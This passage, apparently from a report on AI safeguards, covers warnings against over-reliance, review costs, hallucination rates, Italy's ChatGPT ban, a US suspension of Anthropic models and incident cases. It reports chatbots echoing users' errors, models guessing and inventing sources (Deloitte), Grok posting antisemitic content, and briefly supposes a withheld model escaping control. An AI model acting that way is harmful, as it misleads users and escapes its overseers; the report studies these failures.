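The cheapest remedy is a line under the chat window saying that the model can make mistakes, but the evidence on whether it works is conflicting. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial in which, according to its title, such warnings "fail", while *PaperTrail* (2026), which reviews experiments on reliance, reports that simple disclaimers can work if they stay on the screen. Even an effective general warning doesn't show users which answers are wrong, because it appears beside all of them.

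More specific warnings seem to work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of those given by three language models from different families.

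The doctors given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. That is roughly half the amount by which the errors lowered doctors' scores in the earlier trial, though the models and participants differed. The study's design makes it impossible to tell whether the general figure or the traffic light raised the scores.

The ratings may also help less in practice, because the researchers had inserted the errors and the three rating models had no particular tendency to make them. When a model makes an error on its own, perhaps because a falsehood is common in its training text, other models may well share the error and show a green light.

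Another approach makes people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), one of the studies that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested versions in which participants had to commit to a decision first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones worst. A company that imposes one on its staff should expect complaints, and perhaps more use of personal accounts.

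With a chatbot, it also matters where people record their first judgement. Koyuturk and colleagues' participants ranked the options alone before consulting the assistant, but it still tended to repeat their errors back to them. If someone types "I think the maximum penalty is 10%, is that right?", the chatbot may agree instead of checking. Writing the figure on paper and asking a neutral question would avoid this.

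Sources help more consistently than explanations. *PaperTrail* reports that explanations make people more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong, whereas sources that people can verify reduce reliance on wrong answers and support reliance on correct ones. However, participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, so software that highlights contradictions might be useful. Sources achieve little if nobody opens them. Deloitte Australia delivered a government report that cited works that did not exist.

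Some remedies simply make people slower or more suspicious. *PaperTrail* notes that marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them tell good answers from bad. People who distrust every answer will not accept a wrong one, but they also get no benefit from the model.

These findings suggest that user education should cover how models fail, whereas many courses teach prompting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes teaching people about these failures and replacing benchmark scores with plain summaries of what to expect, since few users know what 85% on a technical test means for their own work. For the design agency, this might mean a page listing ten mistakes the chatbot has made in reading contracts, each next to the clause it misread. No trial has yet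 compared such a course with an ordinary one.

### What review costs and what it catches

Suppose a company drafts 1,000 documents with a model and saves 20 minutes on each, or 333 hours in total. Fifty of the drafts contain a serious error. Reviewers spend six minutes on each document and catch 70% of the errors.

The reviewers find 35 serious errors and miss 15. The review takes 100 hours, so the company keeps 233 of the hours it saved, and each error caught takes nearly three hours of checking. The review is worthwhile if a serious error costs the company more, on average, than that time is worth, and most serious errors probably do. The company should not tell its customers that human review has made the documents safe, because 1.5% of them still contain a serious error.

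The 70% may be too high. If reviewers did only as well as the very experienced radiologists did when given wrong suggestions, about 27 errors would get through. The calculation also leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly "correct" 1% of the 950 error-free documents, they add nine or ten errors to the 15 they missed. At about 3.7%, they would add as many errors as they removed, and the company would have paid for 100 hours of review without reducing the number of errors.

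Suppose 200 of the 1,000 documents are high-risk, such as contracts and price quotations, and contain 30 of the 50 errors. Reviewing only those documents would mean checking 20% of the total, but these contain 60% of the errors.

| Plan | Hours of review | Errors left in high-risk documents | Errors left in the others | Hours still saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 30 | 20 | 333 |
| All documents, 6 minutes each | 100 | 9 | 6 | 233 |
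| High-risk only, 6 minutes each | 20 | 9 | 20 | 313 |
| High-risk only, 15 minutes each, catching 90% | 50 | 3 | 20 | 283 |

The last plan takes half as long as reviewing everything and leaves a third as many errors in the documents where errors do the most damage. It also leaves 20 errors in the other documents, which is tolerable if those are internal memos. The plan relies on somebody sorting the documents correctly beforehand, and a memo counts as high-risk if a colleague will later paste it into a contract.

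A company can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by copying the method of the medical trials. It could plant 20 known errors among the drafts, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before anyone uses the documents. If reviewers find 14, the estimated share is 70%, but with only 20 planted errors, the true share could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare.

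### Why the need for review depends on the model

The number of errors in the drafts depends on the model as well as the work. Models differ greatly in how they respond when they lack an answer, since some acknowledge this and others guess. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The version from October 2026 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

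The firm calls its measure the "hallucination rate", and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore leaves out every question the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

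In autumn 2026, the rate varied widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A reviewer needs to know how many of the answers under review are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows. The firm's overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can use its published figures to estimate results per 1,000 questions for four models.

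| Model | Guessing rate | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 580 | 46 | 374 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 790 | 120 | 90 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 653 | 173 | 174 | 21% |

Fable 5.2 guesses at a higher rate than Opus 5.5, but a smaller share of Fable's answers is wrong because it has more knowledge. Argon's answers need the least checking, but it leaves about half of the questions for someone else to answer, which is a lost benefit of the same kind as a filter's false positives.

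The choice between a cautious model and a knowledgeable one therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how good the review is. Good review helps most with a model that knows a lot and guesses freely. Fable 5.2 gives 210 more correct answers than Carbon, but also 74 more wrong ones. Without review, it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If reviewers catch 70% of the wrong answers, Fable 5.2 leaves only about 22 more wrong ones than Carbon, and the limit rises to more than nine times, leaving aside the cost of the review.

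A low guessing rate does not show that a model is good overall. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. The rate also depends on settings, with Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high effort. New versions can raise or lower it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra lowered OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51% on the older version of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Models, like filters, should therefore be retested after each update.

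These are hard questions that test a model's recall, so the error rates would not carry over to summarising a contract. The test also measures false statements, not omissions. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on a test of software questions because it was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. Omissions, such as the schedule that the design agency's chatbot left out, are especially hard for reviewers to catch, because a reviewer can check every sentence in a summary and still not notice that something is missing. The agency could learn how often omissions happen only by testing the model on contracts its staff have already read in full.

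## What happened when models were withdrawn or withheld

Filters, training and human review are useful only while a company has a model to use, and an authority or a provider can withdraw it. Researchers can learn a lot from sudden withdrawals because the users did not choose to stop and the exact date is known. Such withdrawals provide good evidence of the value of access but weaker evidence of the value of safeguards, since many products without safeguards stay on the market.

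### How Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks

The Italian case began with a software fault. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that ChatGPT reused a pool of connections to a store of user data. If a request was cancelled after it was sent but before its reply arrived, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next person who used it.

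A fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details belonging to 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and fixed the fault the same day. It later told the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, that 440 Italians might have been affected.

The Garante opened an investigation after reading about the leak in the press, but its objections soon went well beyond the leak. On March 30, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) lists four grounds for the order under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law: OpenAI had given people no privacy notice, had no adequate legal basis for training its models on personal data, produced false statements about people,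 and did not check that users met the minimum age of 13 set in its own terms.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On April 11, the Garante agreed to suspend its order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI said on April 28 that it had met those seven, and the service returned that day, as Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reported. The table draws on the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it fined OpenAI.

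| Objection | What OpenAI changed by April 28 | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | Published a notice about training and linked to it before sign-up | A public information campaign, due in May |
| No legal basis for training | Cited its "legitimate interest" and let users opt out | Whether OpenAI had identified any basis before launch |
| False statements about people | Let people request corrections or deletion by form or email | How to correct a model reliably |
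| No age check | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused those under 13, and asked older minors to confirm a parent's consent | Children could enter a false date |

ChatGPT therefore returned with the accuracy problem unsolved, and the Garante still considered it far from resolved in its 2024 decision. None of the nine conditions dealt with the kind of software fault that had started the case.

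*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, an academic critique, calls the ban "a flawed regulatory endeavour" that ignored how generative AI differs from earlier technology. The criticism is only partly fair, because the conditions let OpenAI delete personal data when correcting it was technically impossible.

OpenAI met the first seven conditions in only 17 days. Adding notices, forms and a question about age probably cost the company much less than four weeks' absence from a country where ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users. If those measures would have satisfied the Garante in March, the case is a good example of users losing a product because it lacked a safeguard.

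A stronger age check took longer. In September 2023, OpenAI chose the outside company Yoti, whose options included estimating a user's age from a selfie. The estimates had an error of 1.79 years, so the system could easily mistake a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old.

### The fine and its annulment

In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its 2023 worldwide revenue. The decision divides the fine into three parts.

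- €9 million was for failing to show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began, informing people poorly, and lacking age checks.
- €5.68 million was for failing to run the information campaign properly. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview and notices without first agreeing on the content with the Garante.
- €320,000 was for not reporting the March leak to the Garante. OpenAI had reported it to the Irish authority instead and assumed that the news would reach Italy.

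The leak that prompted the investigation thus accounted for only about 2% of the fine.

On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was recognized as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to the Irish authority. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

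The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because the conduct at issue ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If that is right, there may be no authority that can punish that conduct.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI. The article argues that the 2023 ban still achieved a good deal, because OpenAI changed its product within weeks. OpenAI made those changes in response to losing a market, and the fine cannot have prompted them, since it came a year and a half after ChatGPT returned to Italy.

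### Comparing Italy with its neighbours

Economists quickly saw the ban as a natural experiment, an event that separates people into groups much as a researcher might. They could not just compare Italians before and after March 31, because Easter fell on April 9 and many people would have worked less anyway. Most used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in Italy with the change in countries that kept ChatGPT. In this invented example, the figures are average code changes per developer each week.

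| | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| France | 16 | 17 | +1 |

If Italy had followed the French trend, its developers would have made 21 changes instead of 18. The estimated effect of the ban is therefore −2 − 1 = −3, a fall of about 14%. The method assumes that both countries would have changed by the same amount without the ban, even if they started at different levels. A public holiday only in Italy would break that assumption and look like an effect of losing ChatGPT.

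### Three studies of programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the ban was still in force. They compared over 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

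The 50% refers to releases, which are versions of a program that its developers publish for others to install. The chance that a user published a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The margin of error for this fall runs from about 10% to about 90%. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no clear change. This is weak evidence that the ban halved the amount of work anyone did.

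In 2024, the same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They studied over 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They looked at the four workdays before the ban and the four after, and found no clear overall change in output.

Less experienced users (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) did better without ChatGPT. The share who produced something on a given day rose by about 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect was largest two days after the ban and then shrank. More experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer "issues" (reports of bugs and other tasks), though this drop was only marginally significant.

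Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. Under either explanation, ChatGPT would have been making some users worse off before they lost access to it.

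*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite. The study followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban until four weeks after it. It matched Italian users with similar users abroad and adjusted for differences in public holidays. Productivity, measured mainly by counting code changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% for the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no clear change.

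| Study | Users | Time after the ban began | Overall result | Less experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | First two workdays | Fewer releases by users with an affiliation | No consistent pattern |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | First four workdays | No clear change in output | More output, of better quality |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | Four weeks, plus four after the return | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

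Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the shorter period in the 2024 study, since effects on a software project may take more than a few days to appear. But their own weekly estimates show a fall of 7.9% in the first week, the largest of the four. Differences in the choice of users, comparison countries and measures are therefore a more likely explanation. For example, someone who joined GitHub in 2017 had six years' experience by 2023 but still counted as "less experienced" in the 2024 study.

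Their paper also reports that access to ChatGPT increased knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. This figure comes from comparing the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so access alone cannot explain the increase.

Many Italians still had some access to AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, both of which can hide a user's location. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for completing code, also remained available. The studies therefore measure the effect of making ChatGPT harder to use, and losing all such tools could have a larger effect. All the studies rely on public projects, which exclude most of the code that companies write for themselves.

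### Analysts and share prices

Financial analysts allow a cleaner comparison, because analysts in Italy and abroad often cover the same company. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same company. Forecasts also became less accurate. The effects were stronger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT caused them.

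The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell Italian shares also widened. Traders usually widen this gap when they fear the people they trade with know more than they do. So the ban seems to have affected investors who had never used ChatGPT.

An earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), reported a more dramatic result. Shares in Italian firms more exposed to ChatGPT did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Exposure means how much of a firm's work the technology could affect, not how much the firm used it.

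Four weeks without a chatbot could hardly justify such a fall. If a company's shares are worth 15 years of its profits, losing all its profit for four weeks would reduce their value by only about 0.5%. Investors may have feared longer restrictions, and something else may also have hurt these firms. The shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole, so the 9% is a difference between companies rather than a national loss.

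### Losing access is not the same as lacking safeguards

These studies are often relevant to arguments about safeguards, but none measures what safeguards do. ChatGPT had the same weaknesses in France and Italy before the ban, and only access to it differed during the ban.

| Place and time | Did ChatGPT have the new safeguards? | Could people use it normally? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and France, before the ban | No | Yes |
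| Italy, during the ban | No | No |
| France, during the ban | Not yet in full | Yes |
| Italy, after April 28 | Yes | Yes |
| France, after April 28 | Some of them | Yes |

Comparing Italy with France during the ban shows how much harm losing ChatGPT did. Attributing that harm to missing safeguards also requires showing that the safeguards would have prevented the ban. Italians lost access because of the product's faults, the Garante's decision to act and OpenAI's decision to block the whole service. The faults alone were not enough, since French users kept access to a product with the same faults.

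Comparing Italy before and after the ban comes closer to testing the safeguards. Bonabi and colleagues found that programmers were about as productive after ChatGPT returned as they had been before the ban. This suggests that the notices, forms and age question did not hinder them, so the share of value lost to these safeguards (b in the earlier formula) was probably small. The study did not measure the main benefit, which was people's greater control over their personal data.

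The same arithmetic can include the risk of withdrawal. Suppose a chatbot is worth €100 million a month to a country's users, and its missing safeguards create a 5% chance each year that they lose it for a month. The expected loss is €5 million a year, or about 0.4% of the yearly benefit of €1,200 million. A safeguard that removes the risk is worth having if it costs less than €5 million a year, including the value of any uses it blocks. Even if users were certain to lose the chatbot for four weeks every year, they would lose only about 8% of the benefit.

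Short withdrawals therefore cannot support the claim that *much* of the benefit will never be realised. For that to happen, withdrawals would have to last far longer or make companies reluctant to build on the models. The share prices suggest such reluctance but do not establish it.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order was based on national security concerns and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

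ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the order to fears about cybersecurity. The government lifted it on June 30, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that enhanced safeguards had addressed the government's concerns. If so, better safeguards helped restore access, as they had in Italy. The original safeguards may still have been adequate, because a government can restrict a model out of excessive caution.

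An American company with only American staff lost access to the models because of an order about foreigners. Anthropic presumably had no quick and reliable way to check the nationality of every user, including its business customers' employees. Providers that can tell groups of users apart can limit the disruption, as Character.AI did when it restricted minors but kept serving adults.

Researchers have not measured the effects of this withdrawal as they did in Italy. Every country lost the models at once, so they cannot compare an affected country with an unaffected one, as they did with Italy and France. A study could instead compare businesses that relied heavily on Fable 5 with similar businesses that used other models. It would need the providers' usage records or the businesses' own accounts.

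The order named two models, so customers could switch to others. Their loss was the difference in value between the model they wanted and the next best one, plus the cost of switching. For example, if the online shop's refund agent was worth 3 per task on Fable 5 and 2 on another model, the shop would lose 19,000 over 19 days at 1,000 tasks a day. If moving the agent and retesting its filters cost 5,000, the total would be 24,000. With no alternative model, the shop would lose 57,000. A deployer can reduce this risk by testing a second model in advance, whatever safeguards its main provider has.

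### Models that customers have never had

A provider can also decide not to release a model, or to withhold some of its capabilities. For example, Anthropic kept Fable 5 from answering most biology questions until it had a more precise filter.

When a provider withholds a whole model, nobody outside the company loses a service they were using, so a before-and-after comparison is impossible. Customers instead miss out on whatever they could have done with the model. Estimating that loss would require knowing how useful the model is and how often it would cause harm.

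Withholding a model for safety reasons is closer to the original argument than Italy's case. OpenAI could satisfy the Garante's first conditions with notices, forms and a question about age, but if a dangerous model has no adequate safeguard yet, customers have to wait until someone develops one.

The loss from withholding a model depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose a model would bring its users €10 billion a year but had a 2% yearly chance of causing €1,000 billion of damage. The expected damage would be €20 billion a year, so withholding the model would leave society €10 billion a year better off. Releasing it would bring a net benefit only if a safeguard cut the yearly risk to below 1%. If the damage were only €100 billion, the expected damage would be €2 billion a year, and withholding the model would cost society €8 billion a year.

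A provider could also keep such a model for internal use only, which would give it the direct benefits but deny them to its customers. The model would still be dangerous, because if it escaped its developer's control, it could harm people who had never been allowed to use it.

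## Case reports from five companies

Damage comes far more often from something a model writes, or from a file an employee gives it, than from a government cutting off access to the model. Rulings, company statements and news reports on such failures contain facts that experiments lack, such as who noticed the mistake, who paid for it and what the company changed afterwards. They are less reliable about causes, because companies word their explanations of embarrassing failures carefully and may settle before a court can examine them.

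### Samsung: confidential code in a public chatbot

In the spring of 2023, developers at Samsung Electronics entered internal source code into ChatGPT, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. SamMobile, which covers Samsung, reports that staff also entered measurements from chip-making equipment. The problem was that the text went to servers Samsung did not control. Nothing suggests that the chatbot malfunctioned.

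Samsung responded within weeks by banning such tools. Bloomberg's *Samsung Bans Generative AI Use by Staff After ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023) reported the ban from an internal memo, which a Samsung spokesperson confirmed. The ban covered the company's computers, tablets, phones and internal networks, according to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade journal. Samsung had less control over employees' own devices, so it asked them not to enter company information there and warned that they could be fired for a breach.

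*Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) reports that the notice went to one division, which makes phones and home appliances, although headlines described a ban across all of Samsung. Measurements from chip-making equipment would normally belong to another part of the company, so the staff who received the notice may not have been the ones who leaked the data.

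Nobody outside Samsung can say how much the leak cost. The memo mentioned it without giving specifics, Fortune (2023) reported. Samsung feared that outside companies might store the data, never delete it and possibly show it to other users. SamMobile goes further, saying that the information apparently became a permanent part of the AI's "learning database". Even if OpenAI trained on the text, a rival might not be able to extract it. The loss from this failure (L in the earlier formula) may have been very large or close to zero.

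The ban also took away the time that chatbots save. The Danish workers surveyed by Humlum and Vestergaard reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. At that rate, a ban on 1,000 users who each work 40 hours a week would lose 1,200 hours a week. Samsung's engineers may have saved more or less than that, but this kind of loss continues every week and nobody reports it as an incident.

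Samsung still intended to use the technology. The Decoder reported that the company planned new security policies and its own models, and in November 2023 Samsung announced a language model called Samsung Gauss. The case therefore supports the claim that a company can lose benefits when safeguards are missing, but here employees started using ChatGPT before they had a safe way to do so, and the company stopped them after a leak.

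OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise, its business version, until August 2023, so Samsung could not yet buy a business account with a contract covering confidentiality, which would have been a cheap safeguard. Software that scans uploads could have caught passwords and perhaps source code, but it would have had more trouble with a table of measurements, which looks like any other table. That spring, Samsung probably had to choose between a ban, clear rules with some risk of another leak, and building its own tool.

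### Deloitte Australia: an approved tool and invented sources

Deloitte Australia already had the kind of tool that Samsung lacked. It had a contract worth about A$440,000 with Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Its staff used GPT-4o through software that the department had licensed and hosted on its own cloud account, according to *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*. This arrangement reduced the risk of a leak but did not ensure that the model's references were real.

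The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found errors in it and told the media (Newsday, 2025). The report contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment and three academic references that did not exist (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Some of the invented works were attributed to professors at Lund University in Sweden and at Rudge's university, which may have made them easier for him to spot.

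After a journalist asked about the errors, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wrote to Deloitte that the allegations were serious and asked for a response by the end of the day. The department posted a corrected version on its website on the Friday before a long weekend in early October. Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, rewritten the reference list and corrected typing errors. It also disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, which the July version had not mentioned.

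Deloitte repaid just over A$97,000, a departmental spokesperson told CFO Dive. That is about 22% of the contract's value, so the government still paid roughly A$343,000 for a report that Deloitte had to correct in public.

Deloitte maintains that the review's substance stands (Malay Mail, 2025). This could be true, since a consultant may reach a sound conclusion and then use a model to add supporting references. But readers use references to check the reasoning. Once they know that a court quotation is false, they have to work out for themselves which findings depended on it.

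Checking the references would have been cheap. If the report had 150 references and a reviewer paid A$300 an hour spent five minutes opening each one and comparing it with the text, the check would take 12.5 hours and cost A$3,750, less than 4% of the refund. It would catch invented works and quotations but might miss real sources that the report had misinterpreted.

A firm might still skip the check if it considered only the risk of a refund. If one report in ten contained invented references and outsiders noticed one in ten of those reports, the expected refund would be A$970 per report, well below the A$3,750 cost of the check. Reputational damage would add to the expected loss, perhaps by much more than the refund. A client can also change the calculation by requiring a list of who opened each source.

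The publicly known fixes were a corrected document, a disclosure and a refund. A disclosure might make readers more careful, but it leaves the checking to them. Experiments on human review suggest that a general request for "human oversight" would achieve little. Opening every cited source, by contrast, is a specific task, and a manager can confirm that someone has done it.

Lawyers have made similar mistakes. Petition's *Quiz*, citing the Financial Times, reports that a 2026 court filing by the leading American firm Sullivan & Cromwell misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code and misidentified several decisions. The opposing lawyers, who had a strong reason to check every line, found the errors.

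### Air Canada: a wrong answer of uncertain origin

Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as a warning to companies that use AI, though the airline's chatbot may have had little in common with ChatGPT. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, issued the ruling.

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price and applied for the reduction on November 17.

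Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada said it had offered a C$200 coupon, but Moffatt had not accepted it. The case went to the tribunal, where Moffatt appeared without a lawyer.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain why, so the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

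The tribunal also rejected the idea that linking to the correct page was enough. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, and Air Canada did not explain why they should have to check one against the other. This reasoning is a serious problem for companies that rely on a link or notice to correct false answers. However, the tribunal did not decide whether a clear contract term would protect a company, because Air Canada mentioned its terms without providing a copy.

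The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages calculation contains two addition errors, each of which cost Moffatt C$10. The two fares paid, C$794.98 and C$845.38, total C$1,640.36 rather than the stated C$1,630.36. The reduced outbound fare, with taxes and charges, totals C$464.23 rather than the stated C$474.23. With correct sums, the damages would have been C$670.88. Human review can evidently miss plain errors, even in a short legal decision.

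Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* concludes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. A ChatGPT-class model is unlikely, since the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot could still have used a language model, because GPT-3 was already available to businesses through OpenAI's API. But the reply had the fixed wording, emphasis and link one would expect from stored text, and the airline expected to correct it by updating the chatbot.

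If the text was stored, the airline could safeguard it by ordinary proofreading. An employee could compare 200 stored answers with the airline's policies in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each, and each corrected answer would stay correct until the policy changed. A language model might word its answer differently each time, so checking it once would be much less useful. The airline would need to supply the current policy with each question and test a range of wordings.

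The case is more informative about liability than about how language models fail. It is also a limited precedent because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. The C$812.02 the airline was ordered to pay is probably less than the total harm, since other passengers may have received the same answer. If only one in twenty misled passengers pursued a claim and won this amount, the airline would pay an average of about C$41 per misled passenger, and the other nineteen would bear their own losses.

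### xAI: Grok's sixteen hours

xAI's chatbot Grok could reply publicly to users of X, the social network that belongs to the same company, while Air Canada's false answer reached customers one at a time. The company's owner, Elon Musk, wanted Grok to be less "politically correct" and announced on July 4, 2025 that it had improved significantly, according to *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Within days, Grok repeated antisemitic memes, expressed support for Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

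xAI traced the posts to an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, it said the update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They led Grok to mirror the tone and context of other posts on X, even when those posts were extremist, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

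The faulty code stayed live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI froze Grok's account on X on the evening of July 8, though people could still talk to the chatbot privately. The freeze stopped the posts that could reach the largest audience. xAI also deleted posts, removed the old code, reorganised the system and apologised.

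Musk gave a somewhat different explanation, saying that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too easy to manipulate. Talia Ringer, an outside computer scientist, suspected that xAI had quietly begun using its next model, Grok 4. If so, xAI would probably have to retrain it, and filters or new instructions would be "Band-Aids", Ringer said in *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Ringer said this before xAI published its own account, in which it blamed the instructions and not the model. Outsiders could not inspect the system to determine the cause.

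xAI's first response included action to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). This suggests that xAI previously had no such check or that the check was too weak. A simple filter on Grok's posts might have been enough to protect people reading X, since ready-made filters are built to detect hate speech, among other things.

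Even a mediocre filter could have alerted xAI to the problem. If a filter detects 75% of hateful posts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses five in a row is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. In practice, similar posts might all escape the filter for the same reason, so the true chance would be higher. After a handful of detections, xAI could have paused the account and asked someone to look. It might also have caught the fault before launch by testing the update on a few hundred provocative posts.

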